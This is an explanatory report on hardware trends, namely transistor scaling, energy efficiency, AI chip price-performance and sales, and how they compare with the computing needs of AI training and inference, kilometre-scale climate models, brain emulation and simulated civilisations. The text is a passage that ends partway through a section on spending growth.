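# Can hardware progress keep meeting the computing needs of AI and very large simulations?

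## How computing hardware has improved and how an AI chip is made

Computers do their arithmetic on chips, pieces of silicon that each carry up to billions of tiny electrical switches called transistors. Since the 1960s, new chips have done more and more work for the same money and electricity. Companies that build advanced AI systems depend heavily on that improvement, and so do researchers who run very large simulations, for example of the climate or the brain. Whether hardware can keep meeting their needs depends on what "progress" means. It could mean more transistors on each chip, more operations per dollar or per joule of energy, or just more chips.

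Each of these can stop at a different time, and one may already have stopped. Constantin reported in the 2023 essay *The Transistor Cliff* that the number of transistors on a chip was still rising, but the cost of each transistor had stopped falling in 2011. Yet AI hardware kept providing more computation per dollar. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on AI and its inputs, published figures in *What you need to know about AI chips* showing that Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022 cost six times as much as its 2016 counterpart but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. People who say transistor progress is dead and people who say AI hardware is improving fast may therefore both be right.

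### Units and growth rates

The basic unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one multiplication or addition of two numbers. A computer's speed is the number of these it does per second (FLOP/s). A machine that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take a million seconds, a little under twelve days, to finish a job of 10²¹ FLOP. "Compute" is the general word for calculation, whether measured in total operations or in operations per second.

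AI chips differ so much that analysts often express their capacity in terms of a reference chip. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100e by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations per second on its specification sheet by the H100's figure, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, thus count as 2.3 million H100e. A chip's speed means little unless the precision is also given, because a chip usually does about twice as many operations per second when each number takes up half as many bits.

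An H100e also measures theoretical performance. Actual speed depends on how quickly memory supplies the chip with data and how quickly chips pass data to one another. According to a November 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity counted in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold.

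Price-performance is the computing capacity that a dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI calculates a quarterly figure by dividing the combined performance of all chips sold by the total spent on them, so chips that account for more of the spending count more. Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, which equals FLOP/s per watt. Both figures usually describe the chip alone, but Epoch AI estimates that a working data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it.

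Growth rates appear sometimes as a yearly factor and sometimes as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln g, or about 0.693 ÷ ln g.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, the price-performance of AI chips is currently growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, doubling every 1.7 years, and new capacity (the combined computing power of the AI chips sold in a period) is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of one over the doubling time in years, so a doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year.

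### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and Koomey's law

Moore's law began as an argument about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, pointed out that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* page recounts, and engineers came to treat the forecast as a target.

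Chipmakers kept up with Moore's 1975 forecast for a long time. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) found that the number of transistors on a microprocessor doubled about every 1.8 years between 1971 and 2006. In *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, Hennessy and Patterson (2019) compared Intel's chips with the forecast and found that they began to fall behind around 2000. By 2018 the chips were behind by a factor of roughly 15.

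Extra transistors would have been of little use if each had gone on drawing the same power, since the chip would have overheated. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues showed why this need not happen. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the arithmetic. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage too, by a factor κ, typically 1.4. The power that a square millimetre of chip consumes is the product of four things: the number of gates (small groups of transistors) in that area, the electrical capacitance that each gate has to charge, the clock rate, and the square of the voltage. These change as follows:

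κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1.

In the ideal case, each generation of chips would have twice as many gates, each running 1.4 times as fast, and would give off no more heat per square millimetre. The energy needed to switch a gate once would fall by a factor of κ³, or about 2.7. Real chips never followed this ideal exactly. Designers kept the supply at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and power density rose slowly even in the years when voltage was falling.

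It ended because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leak grows quickly as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge put the practical minimum supply voltage for silicon not far below 1 volt. The insulating layer inside the transistor had also become too thin. At 1.2 nanometres, about five atoms, electrons tunnelled through it, according to the engineering newsletter of The Ganssle Group, and manufacturers had to change to a different material. If the voltage is fixed, the last term in the formula above becomes 1 and the product is κ², so every new generation would give off twice as much heat per square millimetre. Even at a constant clock speed, the heat would rise 1.4-fold.

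Processor clock speeds have stayed at about 3 to 4 gigahertz since the early 2000s, according to the review *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026), and the speed of a single stream of instructions has been nearly flat since 2010. Estimates of when Dennard scaling ended range from 2000 to 2012, with the mid-2000s as the usual compromise. Much of the disagreement arises because people track different measures. Gains in energy efficiency slowed first, and then clock speeds levelled off. Hennessy and Patterson, who look at power per unit of area, find that Dennard scaling weakened markedly in 2007 and had almost ended by 2012.

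The third regularity, Koomey's law, concerns energy efficiency. Koomey and colleagues studied computers built between 1946 and 2009. They divided the number of computations each could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used, and found that the result doubled every 1.57 years. The trend began before chips existed. Efficiency doubled even faster, every 1.35 years, among the vacuum-tube machines of 1946 to 1958, so rapid gains have not always depended on shrinking transistors.

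Gains in energy efficiency did slow when Dennard scaling failed. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey went back to the same data and found that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. Newer figures from the chip designer AMD, for 2008 to 2016, match that slower rate almost exactly. Over ten years, the old rate multiplies efficiency by about 83, and the new one by about 14.

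The current rate at which AI chips are becoming more efficient is a little uncertain. Epoch AI says that leading chips improve by roughly 40% a year, but also that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020. That is an improvement of about 32% a year, which is nearer to the lower figure and close to Koomey's rate for ordinary computers since 2000.

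### More cores, then specialised chips

Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)*, breaks down the sources of a roughly million-fold improvement in microprocessors over forty years. Wider data paths gave a factor of about 4, executing several instructions at once gave 10 to 20, and going from one processor, or core, per chip to 32 gave 32. The rest came from raising the clock rate from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz. Once clock rates stopped rising, designers relied on adding cores.

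Cores help only as far as a program can divide its work among them. If a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence, N cores speed the program up by

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N),

a relation known as Amdahl's law. With just 1% of the work in sequence, 64 cores run a program less than 40 times as fast as one core does, and all 64 draw power throughout. AI escapes most of this penalty, because a neural network consists largely of multiplications of big tables of numbers, and thousands of those can go on side by side. Simulations are a mixed case. A climate model can share out the map among many processors, but it has to finish one moment before it starts the next.

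Work that divides so well also suits a simpler kind of chip. According to January 2026 slides by Hennessy from Stanford University, an 8-bit addition in a conventional processor takes 0.03 picojoules of energy, while handling the instruction for it takes 20 to 40 picojoules and fetching a number from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 or more. A chip avoids most of that overhead if each instruction triggers many multiplications and each number it fetches is reused. Control circuits take up 30% of a conventional Intel core but 2% of Google's second-generation TPU, which was designed only for neural networks. Nvidia reached a similar design by adapting its graphics processors (GPUs), which already did many simple calculations in parallel.

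Specialisation let AI chips keep improving after the cost of a transistor stopped falling, but some of the gains cannot be repeated. AI developers have cut the usual precision of their numbers from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Hennessy's slides also describe the easy gains from specialised designs as "largely harvested".

### Spending and price-performance

The capacity that buyers acquire in a year is the money they spend multiplied by what each dollar buys. It follows that

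growth in capacity bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance.

Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $3.8 billion on the AI chips it tracks in the first quarter of 2023 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, 16 times as much in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computing capacity added each quarter grew about 40-fold, or a little over five doublings. Four of those doublings came from higher spending and only one and a third from better performance per dollar.

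The identity is true by definition and can't be used to make predictions, but it is useful for distinguishing two ways growth could slow. New capacity would grow only as fast as price-performance if spending levelled off, and only as fast as budgets if price-performance stalled. The two factors are not independent, because strong demand lets a chip designer charge more, which lowers price-performance even when the chip itself has improved.

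Similarly, growth in power use equals growth in computing capacity divided by growth in energy efficiency. Epoch AI finds that energy efficiency and price-performance have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on AI chips has added a roughly constant number of watts.

### From design to data centre

Buyers can get only as many AI chips as factories produce, and making a chip takes a long chain of companies, starting with a designer. Nvidia is the largest designer. AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei also design AI chips, some with partners. Google decides the overall architecture of its TPU chips, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with the factory (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Amazon works with Marvell and Alchip. Designing an advanced chip takes a year or more, and engineers tailor the design to one process node, which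 is a generation of manufacturing at a specific factory.

That factory nearly always belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes almost all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. (Huawei, which US export controls have cut off from TSMC, relies on a separate supply chain.) The chips are made on a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the steps that follow. Specialists first turn the design into a set of photomasks, which work like stencils. Machines at the factory coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and expose it to ultraviolet light in the pattern of a mask. They then develop the coating to remove part of it, etch away the material this exposes, and wash off the remaining coating. Other machines implant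 atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or polish the surface flat. The cycle repeats for each layer, first to build the transistors and then to build the metal wiring that connects them. The whole process takes hundreds of steps. Each step treats the whole wafer, so trillions of transistors are made together.

The factory needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print with EUV light, one of which weighs 165 tons.

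A saw then cuts the finished wafer into rectangular dies, and testers discard the faulty ones. The yield, the share of dies that pass, has a large effect on cost. To work as an AI chip, a good die also needs memory close by. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies and running vertical connections through them. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which mounts them next to the processor on an interposer, a slice of silicon with dense wiring that carries data between the memory and the processor. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main version is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. An H100 package holds one large processor die and six memory stacks, though most models ship with five of the six enabled.

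The package goes onto a circuit board, boards go into servers, and servers go into racks. The price of the chips does not include the other equipment they need, such as conventional processors to direct the work, network switches, storage, power supplies and cooling, or the building and its land. Epoch AI leaves all of this out when it estimates what a chip costs to produce. Installation also takes time, so some of the chips sold in a given quarter are not yet running when it ends.

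The company that owns a data centre is not always the one that uses it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has an estimated computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

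## How much computing AI and very large simulations need

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. This takes computing power, and so does each use of the finished model, called inference. Outsiders know more about the computing used for training. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Developers used more chips at once, trained for longer and switched to better chips, and the cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year.

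The trend is well supported only up to early 2025. There is little data on the leading companies' newer models, as Epoch AI noted in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A figure released in December 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, fits the trend badly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outside estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high.

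An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and training runs usually reach about 40% of a chip's rated speed. At that pace, 100,000 H100s would take a month to do 10²⁶ operations, which is Kaplan's ceiling, and Colossus 2 would take about two days. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If that number had grown fivefold each year, it would have passed 5 × 10²⁷ by late 2026, more than fifty times Kaplan's ceiling.

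The two figures do not quite contradict each other, since Epoch AI follows the largest models of each period and Kaplan described most of one company's models. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread about the announcement, Anthropic has clarified that the count includes the later stages of training. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov lowered his earlier guess of about 3 × 10²⁶ for the company's Opus 4 models but thought that its very largest models probably did exceed 10²⁶. Nesov's figures are informed guesses, but Kaplan's statement is first-hand, and it makes the fivefold trend a poor guide to how much computing a leading model of 2026 needed.

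### Doing more with fewer operations

Kaplan's explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning better model designs, training methods and data that let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Measuring this progress requires statistics, because models have become larger and better designed at the same time. Epoch AI places many models on one scale of ability and uses the available information about each model's compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain from software at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and less than 3 × 10²⁴ in two.

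The sixfold figure is uncertain because it depends on which models the researchers include. If a company makes up for mediocre algorithms with a huge amount of compute, the next model of equal ability will look extremely efficient. Many improvements also help only large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. The design might save a tenth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations and three-quarters in a run of 10²⁵, so a developer with few chips would gain little from it.

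Some of the progress came after pretraining, the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's "loss" measures how badly it does so. In the next phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from Kaplan's data that the successive Claude models Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Test conditions differed between models, so small gaps mean little, but these cases show ability rising without better pretraining.

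Cheaper training has not so far reduced the industry's need for chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, and growing fourfold a year, even though most of the company's models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. When training is cheaper, a developer can attempt a better model for the same money, and a better model attracts more use. The search for better algorithms also takes a lot of computing, since researchers have to test each idea and some ideas can only be shown to work at large scale. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

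### Experiments and inference

A rough calculation suggests that only a small share of that money can have gone on the final training of the models Anthropic released. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. If each H100e is rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and runs at 40% of that speed, this capacity can do about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use less than 1% of that.

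The rest goes to experiments, to models that never reach the public, and to customers. Companies rarely publish the split, but there are some figures:

| Company and period | Research and training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million |

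Epoch AI took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, from the documents they had to publish when they sold shares to the public. The Anthropic row is less reliable because it comes from press reports, and Epoch AI worked out the inference cost from a reported profit margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. At OpenAI, research and inference each used about half of the compute in 2025. Research had the larger share in 2024, and Epoch AI had earlier found that most of that year's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

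Inference catches up with training for an arithmetical reason. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (each of the model's internal numbers) and each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token that it reads or writes. In symbols, with N parameters, D training tokens and T tokens in use,

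training ≈ 6 × N × D and inference ≈ 2 × N × T.

The two are equal when T is three times D, whatever the size of the model. Nesov now guesses that an Opus 4 model has about 450 billion parameters active at any moment and was trained on 60 tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. The rule then gives 7 × 10²⁵ operations for training, which is consistent with Kaplan's statement. Customers' use would require as many operations after 81 trillion tokens. With 100 million users, that is about 800,000 tokens each, which is a lot of conversation, but a software agent can use that many in a single long task.

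Research also increasingly involves inference. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to produce huge numbers of trial answers. Researchers have also become heavy users of their own products. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. That growth can't last long, but it shows how a research department's computing needs can jump even if the models it trains stay the same size.

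OpenAI offers the best view of total demand because it has disclosed how much electrical power its computers can draw. That capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into computing capacity, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI rented Nvidia's chips in the proportions in which Nvidia sold them, and estimates 1.74 million H100e for the end of 2025. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million. The estimates for 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from the cloud bill. The power-based estimates imply that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years.

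That is faster than the world's supply of AI chips has grown, and it was possible because the leading developers started with a small share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers used less than half. Much of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose advertisements and posts on social networks. If the two companies started at 20% and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their capacity could grow only as fast as the supply.

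### Climate models

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and works out how air, water and heat move between them, one time step after another. Its appetite for computing follows from geometry. If scientists halve the horizontal spacing of the grid, four times as many columns of cells cover the Earth. They also have to halve the time step, because the calculation becomes unstable if wind or waves can cross more than about one cell in a step. The cost therefore rises 4 × 2 = 8 times, or in general

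cost ∝ 1 ÷ (grid spacing)³.

Making the layers thinner as well would bring the factor to 16. Going from the 100-kilometre grids of many long-range climate projections to 1 kilometre takes a million times as much computing, and going to 100 metres multiplies that by another thousand.

Both steps would let the model directly simulate clouds that it otherwise has to approximate. On a coarse grid a thunderstorm is smaller than a cell, so the model has to represent storms with approximate formulas, which are a major source of error in projections. With a grid of about a kilometre, it can simulate the larger storms directly. Simulating the low clouds that cover much of the subtropical ocean and reflect a lot of sunlight requires a grid of 100 metres or less.

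Klocke and colleagues (2025) took the first of these steps for the whole planet in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*. They ran a model of the atmosphere, ocean and land, including the carbon cycle, on a 1.25-kilometre grid, using the supercomputers Alps in Switzerland and JUPITER in Germany. On 20,480 of JUPITER's processors, each of which combines a conventional chip with a GPU of the H100's generation, the model simulated 145.7 days per day of computing. Simulating a century would therefore occupy most of one of the world's largest supercomputers for about 250 days. Climate scientists usually want dozens of such runs to separate the effect of greenhouse gases from chance variation.

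At 100 metres, the same model would need 12.5³, or nearly 2,000, times as much computing. JUPITER would then simulate less than two hours of weather in a day. Keeping the original speed would take about 40 million processors like JUPITER's, if they worked together perfectly. Counting each as one H100e, that is twice the capacity of all the AI chips that companies had sold by the end of 2025. The actual shortfall is larger because climate models rely partly on 64-bit arithmetic, and newer AI chips provide less of it.

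Software can also reduce the computing that simulations need. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on decades of past weather, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single Google chip. But such networks have to learn from observations or conventional simulations. For a climate that nobody has observed, they depend on compute-intensive simulations, so they reduce the number of large runs but don't eliminate the need for them.

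### Brains

Nobody knows how much detail a brain simulation needs. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) defined a series of levels of detail and estimated the computing speed needed to run a human brain in real time at each. The table lists five of these levels to show how widely the estimates vary. The last column assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

| What the simulation keeps track of | Operations per second | H100s |
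|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Individual neurons and their signals | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| Electrical currents in each part of each neuron | 10²² | 10 million |
| Concentrations of chemicals inside the cells | 10²⁵ | 10 billion |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10²⁸ |

In an informal poll at a workshop, experts were asked which level would be enough to reproduce a particular person's mind. Most chose something between the second and fourth rows, which differ by a factor of ten million in computing power. No experiment since then has settled the question.

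*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, which is an easier question than what it takes to copy the brain's workings. One of its methods starts from the synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times per second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate each event, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. After comparing this with three other approaches, Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

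On Carlsmith's central figure, one H100 has the raw speed of a human brain. Current language models make this more plausible. By the rule of thumb above, a model with 450 billion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second uses about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and such models already do a good deal of skilled intellectual work. However, the estimate covers only running a mind. Carlsmith separated the speed of the hardware from the problem of finding the right software, and AI companies spend much of their compute searching for that software.

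Detailed simulation has now been tested at about the level of the table's third row. *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation* (Kuriyama et al., 2025) modelled some 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, dividing each neuron into compartments and calculating the currents in each. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that sustains about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on a standard test, and one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, 9,600 times as many, so simulating one in real time would take about 300,000 Fugakus, or 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP/s.

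That is about thirteen times Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for this level. The gap is small for this subject, especially since simulations like this rarely run at a machine's full speed. The comparison somewhat supports their estimate of the computing needed. It doesn't show whether this level of detail is enough, because the simulated cortex does not learn, receives no realistic sights and sounds, and has no body to control.

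### Simulated civilisations

The largest simulation whose computing needs anyone has seriously tried to estimate is one of all human experience. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) wanted to show that a technically mature civilisation would have enough computing power to simulate the minds of its ancestors. He assumed 100 billion people, roughly the number who have ever lived, 50 years of life each at 30 million seconds a year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for a brain. He gave the total as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. His inputs actually multiply to 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, which is 15 times more, but this difference matters little in an estimate that spans a factor of a thousand.

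How does that compare with the chips that exist? Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that roughly 16 million were running, assuming three months between sale and use. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, the running chips do

16 million × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁹ operations a year.

The world's existing AI chips would need about 2,000 years for 10³³ operations and 2 million years for 10³⁶. Counting 8-bit operations instead would roughly halve these times, but real programs would take longer because they seldom come near the chips' rated speed. Growth in computing capacity matters far more than either correction. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, the chips would pass a total of 10³³ operations in about seven years and 10³⁶ in about thirteen. Few people expect growth like that to last, and the actual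 times depend heavily on when it ends.

To reach his total, Bostrom assumes that a fairly coarse model of the brain is enough. If a simulation had to model the electrical currents in every part of every neuron, each mind would need 10²² operations per second, and the same population would need about 10⁴² operations in total. The same tripling would then have to continue for a quarter of a century.

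Another objection is that simulating the world around the brains would take too much energy. In *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) used the physical links between information and energy to work out the requirements for three simulations: the whole visible universe in the finest detail that physics allows, the Earth alone in the same detail, and the Earth at a lower resolution, just detailed enough to match observations of high-energy neutrinos. He found that each would need far more energy or power than anyone could supply in a universe with physical laws like ours.

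Bostrom anticipated much of this, arguing that a simulation of human minds has to produce only what people notice. It can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and represent distant stars very roughly. When someone looks through a microscope, the program can fill in the detail needed then. He estimated that all of a person's sense impressions amount to so little data that simulating the surroundings adds almost nothing to the computing needed to simulate the brain.

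Vazza's third case partly answers that reply, since it drops all the detail that physicists could not have detected. But Vazza still assumes that the simulation must follow the neutrinos themselves, and a program that only gave the detectors plausible readings would avoid most of the computation. So Vazza's figures are good evidence against simulating a planet's physics, but weak evidence against simulating its inhabitants' experience.

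The shortcut itself takes some computing, because the program has to keep billions of observers' findings consistent with one another and supply correct answers from any computers that its inhabitants build. At Bostrom's lower figure, the brains of the 8 billion people now alive do about 2.5 × 10³¹ operations a year, and the world's AI chips do 2% as many. If the stock of chips kept tripling every year, the chips would overtake the brains in less than four years.

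### Memory and communication

These figures count only arithmetic and leave out the time a chip spends waiting for data. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory and do nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations in the same time, so it has to do about 600 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. A language model writing for a single user does only two per byte, a multiplication and an addition for each one-byte parameter, so the units are idle more than 99% of the time. Companies reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, so that each parameter is read once and used for all of them. The data that the model stores for each conversation can't be shared in this way, and agents that work through long documents produce a lot of it. Waiting for data also slows climate models, which typically run at a few per cent of a machine's rated speed.

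Communication between chips is another limit, and adding chips can make it worse. In the 100-metre climate model, each of the 40 million processors would hold only about a twelfth as many columns of cells as each of JUPITER's processors did. Each would exchange results with its neighbours 12.5 times as often per simulated day and do little arithmetic between exchanges, so it would spend more of its time waiting. A brain simulation is even harder to divide among processors because neurons connect across long distances. To run in real time, the machine must deliver signals between distant processors within about a millisecond, roughly the shortest delay between real neurons.

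Memory is also a constraint. A single H100 is fast enough to meet Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing one four-byte number for each synapse in a human brain would take 0.4 to 4 million gigabytes, the memory of 5,000 to 50,000 H100s.

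## What sales, price and supercomputer records show

Nobody publishes a complete count of the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate it, mostly from company accounts. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter, but not how many chips of each type it sold. Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip types, using Nvidia's statements about what it was shipping, and divides each part by an estimated price. It then compares the result with Nvidia's disclosure that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation.

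This method estimates spending more accurately than the number of chips. If the assumed price is 10% too low, the estimates of chip numbers and performance per dollar will both be about 11% too high, but the spending estimate doesn't change. Epoch AI estimates that between 356,000 and 501,000 H100s were sold in the last quarter of 2023. Its figures for Huawei are rougher because they aren't based on a revenue model, and it warns readers not to take their ranges too literally.

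### Performance per dollar

The growth rate of 49% a year in price-performance is based on 24 chips sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI rated each chip by its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's rating. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarterly averages gives the 49%, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

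Progress was much less steady than the curve suggests. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Such steps are almost inevitable because Epoch AI assigns nearly every chip a single price throughout, so the average can hardly move unless buyers switch to a different chip. The only exceptions are the H100 and the closely related H200, whose joint price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Nvidia's two main Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, rose from 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. Now that the switch is mostly complete, the measure will probably flatten again until the next generation, Rubin, sells in large numbers.

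The recent growth rate of 49% a year is uncertain because it is based on only twelve quarters, which include one large jump when Blackwell arrived. A longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, or growth of 49% a year over nine years. Two chips are also too few to establish a trend, but the match makes it less likely that the recent rate is just a result of Blackwell's timing.

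### New capacity

The figure of 2.5-fold a year for new capacity is an October 2026 estimate by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI and covers only the period since 2024. In 2023 new capacity grew about sixfold. According to Epoch AI, total quarterly sales rose from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to about 534,000 a year later, and Nvidia's sales of H100s alone rose from 32,000 to 422,000. ChatGPT had just appeared, the H100 was new, and the industry was starting from a small base.

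An earlier headline from Epoch AI put the growth at 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The two estimates are compatible. The earlier one is a single curve through quarterly sales from 2022 to late 2025, so it averages the surge of 2023 with the slower growth that followed. If sales grow sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two, the average over the three years is

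(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3.

For anyone who wants to know the current pace, 2.5 is the better number.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the evidence for this is not statistically significant, so steady growth with ordinary quarterly ups and downs could easily have produced the same figures. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is 26% a quarter, and twofold a year is 19%. Those rates are hard to tell apart with only about ten quarters of data when a single supplier can move the total substantially. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs, for example, doubled to 2 million H100e between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026.

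Any recent weakness in growth may also reflect the transition between two generations of chips. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had only recently begun to ship Rubin chips and had not yet counted any sales of them by the quarter that ended in July. A few quarters of Rubin sales should make clear whether growth has slowed. Until then, the absence of a significant slowdown is weak evidence that growth is steady.

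AI developers could keep adding a lot of computing power for some time after chip sales stopped growing, because each year's sales add to the existing stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of all AI computing capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. If sales then stayed at their 2025 level and no chips were retired, the stock would still grow by 67% in 2026 and by 40% in 2027.

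### How much of the growth was money

Dividing the growth in new capacity by the growth in price-performance gives the part that came from spending:

2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.7.

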